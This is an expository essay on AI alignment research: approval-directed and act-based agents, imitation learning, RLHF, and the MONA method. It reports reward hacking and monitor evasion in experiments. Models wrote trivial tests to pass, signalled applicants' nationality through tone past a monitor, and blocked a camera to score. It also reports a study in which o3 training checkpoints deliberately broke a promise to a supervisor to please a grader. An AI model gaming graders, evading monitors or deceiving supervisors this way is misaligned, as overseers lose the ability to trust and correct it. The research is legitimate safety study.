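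Hudson proposes using two forecasters and scoring each by how far it beats the other, while the decision-maker believes the more favourable forecast for each action. If one forecaster reports 20% and the other reports the true 50%, people still choose the better action, and the forecaster that reported 20% scores 0.22 points lower than its rival. Steering people towards a predictable outcome helps both forecasters equally, so neither gains an advantage over the other. The main proof assumes that both have access to the true probabilities, which real forecasters won't. In a toy environment, training on this competitive score kept models from becoming manipulative and removed manipulation they had already learned.

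Developers can also accept that forecasts change the world and try to learn from the result. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* proves that developers can always efficiently find a predictor that influences events and still passes strict tests of calibration, which roughly means that events it rates at 30% happen 30% of the time. The self-consistent forecast of 0.5 would also pass such a test, but it multiplies the risk to the bank. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In their worst case, an app's existing users behave as it predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the data are misleadingly reassuring. They also find, to their surprise, that retraining on such distorted data can improve the guarantees.

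Erasure can remove an oracle's incentive to manipulate its readers, but the company that publishes the answers may still want to influence them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes "performative power", a firm's ability to use its predictions to steer people towards outcomes that profit the firm.

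## Approval-directed agents: acting on predicted human ratings

Christiano's 2012 definition relied on an imagined person who judged the whole future after a process of reflection that nobody could carry out. In December 2014 he proposed something much less demanding. *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital, describes a machine that predicts how a person would rate its next action after perhaps a few hours of thought, and follows that judgement. Christiano called the machine Arthur and the person, its overseer, Hugh.

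### The procedure

Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In symbols,

a* = argmaxₐ E[R(a)]

where R(a) is the rating Hugh would give action a. Omohundro's agent has a similar formula, but it scores the outcomes of an action by its own utility function. If that agent plays chess, it makes the move most likely to win, even if Hugh would call it a blunder. Arthur makes the move that Hugh would rate highest. An action has to look good to both of them, so the quality of Arthur's decisions depends on whichever of the two is less able.

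Arthur also differs from a machine that maximises the total rating it receives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Arthur has 101 decisions to make and that Hugh rates ordinary work at 0.8 each time, for a total of 80.8. Arthur could instead use the first decision to seize the computer on which Hugh enters his ratings. Hugh would rate this at 0, but Arthur could then enter a 1 for each of the other hundred decisions, for a total of 100. A machine that maximised its total would seize the computer. Arthur compares only the ratings for the first decision, 0.8 and 0, and does the ordinary work.

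Christiano gave several reasons for Hugh not to make the decisions himself. The ratings are mostly hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many machines at once and still have free time. The imagined Hugh can also think for longer than any real decision would justify, with help from assistants and powerful computers. And he can rate very small choices. A chess program makes billions of decisions about which continuations to examine, and if Hugh would approve of each one after careful thought, the program as a whole could play far better than he does. Christiano also suggested bootstrapping, in which Arthur helps Hugh oversee a more capable successor.

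About a year later, *Abstract approval-direction*, also on Arbital, gave another reason to rate actions rather than futures. If Arthur must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond, Hugh has to find out where the diamond is to judge which choice leads to the better outcome. But to rate Arthur's choice well enough to guide it, Hugh needs only the same evidence and thinking time as Arthur. Judging an entire future might require Hugh to evaluate billions of years of history and societies stranger to him than ours would be to the first farmers.

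### Three ways to define the rating

Christiano didn't know what an advanced AI would look like, so he assumed a black box would do most of its work and considered what the box might be able to do.

He called natural language the easy case, in which the box can assign a probability to any sentence. The program sends the box a question about how Hugh would rate a certain action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Suppose the box assigns a 60% probability to the answer 0.9, 30% to 0.6 and 10% to 0.2. The expected rating is then 0.54 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.74. The program repeats the question for every action and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Programmers who want a wiser overseer only have to describe one in the question.

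This case was easy because the machine would already have human concepts, but Christiano did not say how anyone would obtain such a machine. Pretraining later came close to providing one. A language model can take the question as input and assign a probability to each possible rating. However, it has learned to predict what text comes next, which may differ from what a particular person would conclude after thinking for several hours. Yudkowsky's complaint about Karnofsky's loop applies here too, because no program can evaluate every possible long plan this way, though it could evaluate a short list of next steps.

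At the opposite extreme, the box can evaluate only precise mathematical statements, such as that a certain algorithm returns y on input x. Programmers would then have to define Hugh and his reflection mathematically. Christiano had written such definitions and was "pretty hesitant" about them. He expected real machines to share some human concepts but not all.

He was least comfortable with a box that could only learn from labelled examples. In this version, Arthur keeps a model that predicts its future observations and the approval each action would get. At every step it takes the action with the highest predicted approval and records what it sees. Hugh can rate any action at any time, including actions Arthur did not take, and Arthur updates its model.

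This Arthur doesn't try to raise its future ratings, but its predictions can still become circular. If it expects an intruder to take over the keyboard and enter the ratings, it will do what the intruder would approve of, which might be what allows the intruder to reach the keyboard. Christiano said that he wouldn't use the method where the stakes were high. By the time of the follow-up, though, he preferred learning from examples, because it turned approval-direction into something that people could "literally build today". Somebody had to produce the examples, so the overseer's reflection could no longer be wholly imaginary. Christiano suggested that it might take the form of week-long sessions between people and existing AI systems.

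### The bridge example

Hugh also has to decide what the numbers mean. Suppose Arthur is considering whether to drive across a bridge. It believes there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Hugh gives the best action a rating of 1 and any other action 0. If the bridge is sound, the best action is to cross, and if not, it is to wait. The expected ratings are

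crossing: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99
waiting: 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Arthur drives across, because this rule rewards it for being right as often as possible, however bad the exceptions are.

Christiano suggested two remedies. Hugh could judge the decision by what Arthur knew at the time, and give crossing a low rating unless Arthur knew the bridge was safe. Hugh could also make his ratings reflect how good or bad each possible result is. Suppose a safe crossing scores 1, a collapse scores −1,000 and waiting scores 0.9 in either case. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01, so Arthur waits. It would cross only if the chance of collapse were below about one in 10,000.

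Christiano thought that Hugh should probably use both remedies. To do so, Hugh would need to understand which possibilities Arthur is considering and make very fine distinctions. If he rescaled the second set of ratings to run from 0 to 1, a collapse would score 0, waiting 0.9999 and a safe crossing 1.

### Mild failures and hidden goals

An agent with a utility function has reason to protect it, as the chess robot did, so its designers may be unable to correct early mistakes in it. Christiano argued that approval-direction avoids this problem. If Hugh would approve of a change to Arthur's reasoning, design or even choice of overseer, Arthur makes the change. Arthur will also switch itself off if Hugh would rate that action highest, even if Arthur believes it could help more by staying on.

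He also expected approval-directed agents to fail mildly. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur works carelessly, and somebody soon notices. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong utility function works hard toward the wrong goal and has a reason to hide it.

That seems right for an overseer who is merely lazy. The argument is weaker when an action looks good to Hugh only because he misunderstands it, since a search for the highest rating may select such actions. Christiano acknowledged in the follow-up that the system might even find actions that distort a person's judgement as soon as the person looks at them. Some AI safety researchers considered this a fatal flaw.

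The 2014 essay lists three main worries. One is that approval-directed agents might be less useful than goal-directed ones unless the overseer is extremely powerful. Another is that examples alone might not be enough to define approval, so the machine would need to share a vocabulary with its programmers. Christiano was cautiously optimistic about both. The third worry, which he thought was probably the most important, is whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without creating goal-directed behaviour inside it.

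Yudkowsky had raised much the same difficulty about oracles. To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to decide which calculations to run, and it might choose them in pursuit of a goal, such as accurate prediction. Christiano proposed making these internal decisions approval-directed as well, so that Arthur runs a calculation because Hugh would approve of running it. He thought this might even be safer than making only Arthur's outward actions approval-directed, because Hugh would disapprove of any part of Arthur that looked for ways to exploit Hugh's mistakes, even if the resulting action got a high rating.

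This can't continue down to the lowest level, because no one is consulted when a processor moves data between registers. At that level a program follows instructions or rules of thumb that somebody chose earlier, and Christiano pointed out that goal-directed programs do the same. He also gave an example from his own programming, a function that used a crude rule to choose between two optimisation methods. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice.

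All this assumes that engineers control how the system works inside. Christiano also considered a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes and keeps those that behave intelligently. He doubted that it could produce an approval-directed agent. An agent might earn approval in every test while pursuing something else, much as evolution selected people for reproducing, yet people don't reliably try to have as many children as possible. He thought people were unlikely to build advanced AI this way. Modern training resembles such a search more than he expected, since it shapes a network by its results. Christiano later dropped his conclusion that approval-direction couldn't work with black-box search, and made that setting his main research priority.

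### From predicted approval to human feedback

A third essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, moved the idea closer to practical machine learning. It assumed a powerful algorithm for episodic reinforcement learning. Christiano finished his doctorate in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he eventually ran the team working on aligning language models, according to Filan, who interviewed him for the podcast AXRP.

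Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, kept the word "overseer" and trained a network to predict the overseer's judgement. Their agents controlled simulated robots or played Atari games. The overseer watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one or two seconds, and chose the better one. The reward predictor then learned to assign rewards that explained these choices, using the formula

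P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the total predicted rewards in the two clips. If r₁ is 2 higher than r₂, the predictor expects people to choose clip 1 about 88% of the time. Meanwhile, the agent learned to maximise predicted reward. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, although nobody had written a formula for a backflip.

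The overseer had to keep giving feedback as the agent improved. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start, the predictor learned only part of what people wanted, and the agent maximised that part. In Pong, a tennis-like game, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

The new method dropped much of the 2014 procedure. Contractors actually made each comparison, in three to five seconds, whereas Hugh's long deliberation was mostly hypothetical. They judged clips of what had happened instead of rating a proposed action in advance. Most importantly, the agent maximised the sum of predicted rewards over time, so it could accept a low reward now for higher ones later, as the machine that seizes Hugh's computer does.

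Comparisons also carry less information than the ratings in the bridge example. If people prefer one option 99% of the time, the formula sets its reward ln(99), or about 4.6, higher than the other's. This gap is the same whether the worse option wastes a minute or destroys a bridge, because it depends only on how consistently people choose.

Approval-direction was only one source of this method. Christiano and colleagues presented their work as scaling up a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and they did not cite the 2014 essay. The main connection is that Christiano wrote the essay and co-wrote the paper.

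A year later, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, defended the shift away from rating single actions. They assumed that people usually find it easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the behaviour that leads to it. A user could then judge results and leave the agent to work out which of its actions had caused them. A user who rates each action by its usefulness has to work that out instead, which leaves the agent less room for ingenuity. Their example of what might be lost was AlphaGo's Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned a game in its favour. They accepted that short-sighted agents, which maximise only the next reward, might be safer in some respects.

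With language models, the method moved partly back toward approval direction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Christiano co-authored, describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3. About 40 contractors supplied the comparisons for the reward model by ranking four to nine responses to each prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage, each episode consisted of one prompt, one response and one score, so the model had no later rewards to plan for. The whole response was like one of Arthur's actions.

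The training program subtracted a penalty from the predicted score:

β × log(probability under the new model / probability under the starting model)

If the new model was ten times as likely as the starting model to give a particular response, the penalty was about 2.3β. The penalty discouraged the model from drifting towards strange text that the reward model overrated.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Christiano had hoped for large improvements like these from a modest amount of human judgement.

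InstructGPT is still not an approval-directed agent in the original sense, because it uses predicted ratings only during training. When somebody uses it, it writes a response without estimating how anyone would rate the alternatives. It also has many overseers rather than one. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model follows the preferences of a specific group, mostly these contractors and the researchers who instructed them. None of these people had the hours of reflection that Christiano imagined for Hugh.

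In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023), Christiano wrote that he still endorsed his reasons for working on human feedback from 2017 to 2020. He has never presented human feedback as a complete solution, and has said that simple versions might not work because people find it hard to evaluate consequences.

### Rewarding one step at a time

The idea of rating actions by foresight returned at Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cite the 2014 essay as having a similar conceptual target. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its current reward plus all the rewards that follow. At each step, a MONA agent maximises only

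r(immediate) + r(approval)

where the approval term is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight and gains nothing from preparing a trick that will pay off in a later step.

In one test, a small version of Google's Gemini model wrote its own test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The overseer checked that the test cases were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Suppose the task is to decide whether a number is prime. If every test case uses a prime, all the answers are correct and a program that always returns "yes" passes. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write easy tests of this kind. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower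 rewards in training but wrote better code, even though both received the same feedback.

In another test, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that the right decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and those of an otherwise identical English applicant with more doubt. The monitor did not detect this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

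The third test was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 for every step. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by first using one to block the camera. This raised its total score if it took fewer than 100 extra steps, and agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do it. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended.

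The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model finish each case and used the result as the approval score. The model soon learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy, and the cheating returned. Approval has to reflect whether an action seems wise to the overseer beforehand. That kind of approval is much closer to Hugh's rating than to a judgement of video clips.

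MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The programming model could still write code that listed the expected answers, and an agent still has a reason to flatter or mislead whoever gives the approval. A MONA agent would also have trouble finding anything like Move 37, because no overseer would have seen the point of it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought people could still detect and correct those systems' cheating. The language-model tests had only two steps each, in settings designed to encourage cheating, so they provide little evidence of how much ability a long-running agent would lose.

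### Models that follow the grader

Christiano thought that if somebody specified the wrong overseer by mistake, the attempt would probably fail harmlessly, since it was unlikely to pick out some other intelligent judge. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers provides another judge, the grader, which is an unintelligent automated process that scores a model's outputs. A model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell such a model from one that is trying to do what the developers want.

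Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and the developers preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. Each copy read about 20 million tokens. The researchers then gave both copies the same tasks and measured

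gap = logit(rate of the style when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the grader opposes it)

where logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. They didn't put the preferences in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test.

To check the method, they first trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method identified the right target for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it showed that the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers blamed that model's training rather than the method, partly because the original model had already favoured the grader.

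They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices between users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, although the increase was weaker and less certain on some tasks.

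In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a file-editing tool, and then couldn't complete its task without that tool. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap in log-odds |
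|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In one example, which the researchers chose because it was striking, the late model recalled that the leadership treated broken promises as a serious failure. It reasoned that the grader would run the tests and fail an honest refusal, then described its plan as "explicit deception" and carried it out. The researchers found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

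These results count against Christiano's expectation of mild failure. The late model was competent and followed a prediction of what its judge would reward, but the judge was the wrong one, so the model lied to a supervisor. The results don't directly test his design, because developers had trained the model on the results of many-step tasks, a method approval-direction was meant to avoid, and no person had considered each action at length. Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of the model that OpenAI never released, so the percentages don't describe the finished o3.

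The behaviour may also be hard to train away. If developers penalise a broken promise, the model might become more honest, or it might only learn that this grader checks for broken promises. Training that rewards cheating appears to strengthen the tendency. The researchers tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to exploit flaws in its tests. For one choice of coding style, this version used the style an average of 86 percentage points more often when it believed the grader preferred it, compared with 33 for the original model. In the same comparison for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the effect rose from 2 points to 15.

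## Imitating the user: act-based agents in 2015 and 2016

By 2015 Christiano regarded the approval-directed agent as one of three kinds of agent that he came to call act-based. The second, an imitation learner, does what the user would do in its place, or would tell it to do. The third, a narrow value learner, works out what the user wants in the near future and acts to bring that about.

If a shopkeeper wants help answering an angry customer's email, an approval-directed assistant chooses the reply the shopkeeper would rate highest, while an imitation learner writes the reply the shopkeeper would have written. A narrow value learner might infer that the shopkeeper wants to keep the customer without paying a refund, and write a reply with that aim.

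### Preferences about the next action

All these systems follow the user's short-term preferences about actions and leave long-term goals to the user. Christiano used chess to show the range of preferences a person can have about one move. He might think castling looks best, want to keep his bishop, want to win, want people to respect his research team, or want a fulfilling life. An act-based agent follows preferences near the start of this list. Christiano admitted he didn't know exactly which differences along the list mattered for safety.

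A short-term preference can still be carefully considered. A later LessWrong post, *act-based = based on short-term preferences-on-reflection*, explains this with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its neural network suggests a move immediately, but the program may choose a different one after examining many continuations. Similarly, an act-based agent tries to take the action the user would prefer on reflection, so it might decline an order that the user would withdraw after more thought.

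Christiano's main argument for these agents was that they would behave acceptably even if they misunderstood people in many ways. Even a very vague understanding of humans is enough to guess that a user would not kill himself, approve of being killed, or want a machine to kill him. He pictured the right behaviour at the centre of a massive crater of "good enough" behaviours. An agent that landed anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating the answer, which would eventually lead it to the centre.

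Yudkowsky objected that a system that predicts people might generalise too far. After seeing many sensible choices, it might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, and then apply this rule with a slightly wrong idea of utility. If killing the user maximised this mistaken utility, the system would predict that the user approved. Christiano was not persuaded, because this would be a very bad prediction of a human being, and he expected a capable predictor to notice that it was at least doubtful.

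Another reader thought the crater argument depended on how the system chooses actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its model of the user badly overrates one action in a million. A system that picks each action about as often as people do will rarely pick one of these. A system that searches a billion actions for the highest predicted rating will come across about a thousand of them and favour the most overrated. This is a reason to prefer imitation to a search for approval, at least where the imitation is accurate.

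### Foresight no better than the user's

Christiano acknowledged that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users. If people can't understand how an action would help them, the agents don't take it. This helps make the agents safe, but it also means they won't act wisely if their users are unwise.

Christiano thought users could keep up with an AI even if they took a few days to make or check a decision that it made in seconds. Users could delegate the checking to people they trusted and use every available technology, including other act-based agents. He offered this as a temporary arrangement, which he wanted to last until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times as capable as it was then.

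Developers can bootstrap an imitation learner through its training data, by recording a person working with an earlier AI and training the next AI to imitate the pair. In Christiano's example, one AI controls a robot's basic motions. A person uses it to carry out a complex task, and developers use the recording to train a second AI to combine the motions in sequence. The person can then use the second AI to demonstrate something harder.

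The process increases ability only if people add more than imitation loses. Suppose that a person working with an AI performs 1.5 times as well as the AI alone, and that a machine trained to imitate them keeps 90% of their performance. Each generation is then 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times as capable as the last, and after three generations the factor is about 2.5. If the person adds only 5%, each generation is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as capable, so it is less capable than the last. These numbers are invented, and real ability doesn't fit on a single scale, but the same condition applies.

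In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano wrote that many AI safety researchers had ignored imitation because they thought it couldn't go beyond human level. He suspected that imitating people assisted by AI could make full use of AI's capabilities, though he called this a big open question.

Leike and colleagues were more doubtful about imitation in 2018. They pointed out that demonstrations have to come from experts, while non-experts can often give feedback, and that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. Imitators that surpassed people usually did so by doing the same things faster and more consistently. Leike and colleagues expected other methods to overtake imitation in the longer term, but thought that imitators might serve as research assistants for the remaining alignment work.

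*Conditioning Predictive Models* proposes a different way past the limit: asking for a prediction about people who don't exist yet. A model trained on today's physics could predict a textbook from a future in which physicists know more. This might yield text that nobody in the training data could have written, though still only text that some conceivable human could write.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, defends the basic idea of act-based agents but rejects bootstrapping. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's later family of bootstrapping methods.) Byrnes notes that even one person considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so no human staff could evaluate all the plans of many AI systems. Developers would need a learned substitute for the supervisor, and it would know only what the supervisor knows. If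 an AI working on new technology considered "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up, the substitute could not tell whether the idea was promising. One commenter answered that the AI must have built the concept from simpler ones, so developers could reward it for explaining the steps until the substitute understood.

### The copycat and the blocks

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano examined the simplest imitation learner, a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Some apparent difficulties were manageable. A person can't be in a robot's situation, but can operate one by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same form as the robot's. If the person sees things that the robot's sensors miss, the robot predicts the person's behaviour as well as it can from its own sensors. The robot can also use ordinary planning software to predict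 a person who is planning.

Imitation is attractive because a machine that copies its user "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't try to take over the world unless its user would. Christiano thought this protection was unusually simple and easy to understand, but found that it breaks down when the machine can't copy the person exactly.

In Christiano's example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. The person obviously wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but never stacks them slowly themselves. Christiano argued that by many natural standards, the best imitation is therefore to fail every time.

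One such standard is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour R to the human's behaviour H, it is

KL(R‖H) = Σₓ R(x) × ln(R(x) / H(x))

where x runs over the possible outcomes, here fast success, slow success and failure. If the robot always fails, R is 1 for failure and H is 0.05, so the divergence is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If the robot ever stacks slowly, the sum includes a division by zero, because the person never does this, and the divergence is infinite. A robot that minimised it would therefore knock the pile over every time.

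The divergence in the other direction, from human to robot, is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person stacks quickly and the robot can't. Pretraining minimises this version, but the total stays finite because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability. If the robot had a tiny chance of stacking quickly, its divergence could also be finite, but its best policy would still be to fail the rest of the time, because the person sometimes fails and never stacks slowly.

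Christiano also thought that failing every time would make the robot hardest to tell apart from the person. This can be checked with the total variation distance,

TV(R, H) = ½ Σₓ |R(x) − H(x)|

which determines how often an ideal judge could tell them apart. If the robot always fails, the distance is ½ × (0.95 + 0 + 0.95) = 0.95. If it stacks slowly 95% of the time and fails 5% of the time, the distance is ½ × (0.95 + 0.95 + 0), which is also 0.95. A judge who sees one attempt, equally likely to come from either of them, can identify its source 97.5% of the time in both cases.

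| Standard | Robot always fails | Robot stacks slowly 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and human do the same thing in separate attempts | 5% | 0.25% |
| KL divergence from robot to human | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| KL divergence from human to robot | infinite | infinite |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The paradox therefore depends on the measure. Total variation gives a tie, which doesn't help the user much, and no measure in the table favours the robot the user wants. A measure based only on whether the blocks ended up stacked would favour it, since the robot and the user both succeed 95% of the time. But somebody has to decide that speed doesn't matter, and it would matter in other tasks, such as catching a falling cup.

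Christiano concluded that developers could still train a machine to imitate people, but couldn't guarantee that it would do only what those people would do. The result would depend on how the machine approximated human behavior it couldn't match. One reader later replied that a good enough predictor would learn every human behavior it was able to learn. The reader thought that complaining that the imitator should simply solve the task amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

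Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, supply part of the missing guarantee. They consider settings that never restart, where one early mistake can completely change later events. Their imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator. Suppose one plausible model of the demonstrator gives a 70% chance of turning left and a 30% chance of turning right, and another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator takes the lower figure for each action, so it turns left 60% of the time, turns right 30% and asks the remaining 10%.

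The questions soon become rare. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in control, Cohen and colleagues also put a limit on its probability with the imitator in control. Their result deals with an imitator that doesn't yet know what the person would do, so it doesn't help the robot in Christiano's example, which knows exactly that but can't do it.

### Meeting halfway

Christiano's remedy was for the person to change. He based it on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two neural networks against each other. A generator produces examples, such as pictures of faces, and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) relates GANs to older work on imitation. In both, one part of the system learns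 a standard for judging behaviour while another learns to meet it.

An ordinary GAN would not solve the block problem. The generator in the original GAN in effect minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. The divergence is 0.59 nats if the robot always fails and 0.66 if it stacks slowly 95% of the time, so the robot would again learn to fail. GAN-based imitation learning has a related weakness in practice. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* calls the method "inherently mode-seeking", meaning that it tends to reproduce a few of the demonstrated behaviours and neglect the others.

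In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano made the human demonstrator a player in the game. Hugh, the human, always completes the task, and within that limit tries to make his work look like that of Arthur, the AI being trained. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to pass for Hugh. Eva, another AI, tries to tell their work apart.

In the blocks example, Eva would soon learn that three-second attempts are Hugh's and ten-second attempts are Arthur's, so Hugh would slow down and take ten seconds. Arthur could copy this, and could no longer pass for Hugh by failing, because Hugh never fails. Hugh's demonstrations would then show the behaviour the user wanted from the start.

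*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. A human player sometimes collects a star, and the AI can't learn to do this. Eva concludes that anyone who collects a star is human. The AI may then keep trying to collect stars and score very little, even if it could match the human's score in other ways. If the human looks at Eva's rule and stops collecting stars, Eva has to find another rule, and the AI can learn to play well using methods available to both.

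The method can teach Arthur whatever falls in the "intersection" of Arthur's abilities and Hugh's. Training fails if Eva can sort the ways of doing a task into two groups, one marked "Hugh" and one marked "Arthur", such that neither player can learn a method from the other's group. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection includes no way of moving, though each of them can move. Arthur therefore can't use this method to learn a task that Hugh can't do, or one that Arthur can do only in an inhuman way. A machine that could prove a theorem by checking a billion cases couldn't be trained to do so until Hugh, with AI help, could demonstrate a proof of that kind. The scheme depends on bootstrapping for anything more advanced, and Christiano was less sure that bootstrapping would work here than for approval-directed agents.

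Eva has to be able to tell success from failure, and Hugh has to understand Eva's rule well enough to avoid detection, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Experience with GANs also suggested that Eva and Arthur would need to be about equally good. The advantage is that the game doesn't reward Arthur for its effects on the outside world. If Arthur did something catastrophic that Hugh would never do, Eva could use that to tell them apart.

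Playing the whole game for every decision would take far too much work, so Christiano combined it with the random checks of his counterfactual oversight. The system usually carries out Arthur's action immediately, but occasionally it pauses and Hugh chooses an action without seeing Arthur's. Eva sees both actions and guesses which is which. It gains a point if it is right and loses one if it is wrong, and Arthur's score is the reverse.

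Christiano noted that researchers already did some of this informally, by choosing tasks the available systems could perform and demonstrating them in ways those systems could copy.

### Imitation as ordinary machine learning

In *How common is imitation?* (4 February 2016), Christiano argued that imitation was already a dominant way to train machines. Few researchers described their work as imitation learning, but object recognition systems copied the people who had labelled the pictures, translation systems copied translators, and speech recognition systems copied transcribers. The main exceptions were reinforcement learning and programs that played games to win, though even there a recent result in Go had begun with copying experts.

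In each of the examples, someone performs one job so that a machine can learn it, which limits the machine to jobs that people have recorded in this way. None of the examples involves predicting unlabelled text, although ordinary writing is also a record of human behaviour and covers almost everything people discuss. Christiano saw how widespread imitation was, but he did not suggest that imitating ordinary writing could produce one system for many tasks.

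He expected that these methods "may simply stop working" as they scaled up, rather than become dangerous, and that developers would replace or augment them. Language model developers have generally augmented them. Pretraining continued to improve with more data and computing power, and developers added human feedback and reinforcement learning.

Christiano expected trouble because he thought imitating a person doing a task is often harder than doing the task. A chess program can beat everyone without knowing how any human plays, whereas an imitator has to reproduce the player's habits and mistakes. Building on this, another writer later worried that dangerous AI might come before safe imitators, because it needs only a rough model of people, while a safe imitator needs an accurate model of their values. Someone else answered that an imitator only has to predict people in the situations it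 will meet, and that an AI capable of taking over the world would have to model human strategy in detail anyway.

A dispute from 2026 concerns whether imitation can teach a model to keep learning. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, Byrnes imagines a language model trained on data without any linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. People then give the finished model several textbooks and ask it to go beyond them. Byrnes predicts that it would fail. A student who reads the same books for months changes the connections in her brain, and can later understand sentences that meant nothing to her at first. The model's parameters stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the books anew for every token, in a limited number of steps.

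A commenter replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write useful ones. The commenter also thought a model might already know enough from pretraining to automate AI research without learning anything as large as a new branch of mathematics. Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes described it. But Byrnes and the commenter both accepted that developers might need to add something to imitation, roughly as Christiano had expected.

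### Whether a good imitator could be dangerous

The most thorough defence of imitation is Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, published in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They start from the fact that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had it. A machine that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a terrible imitation of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Anyone who predicts such a result therefore needs to defend every step of the argument. Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary.

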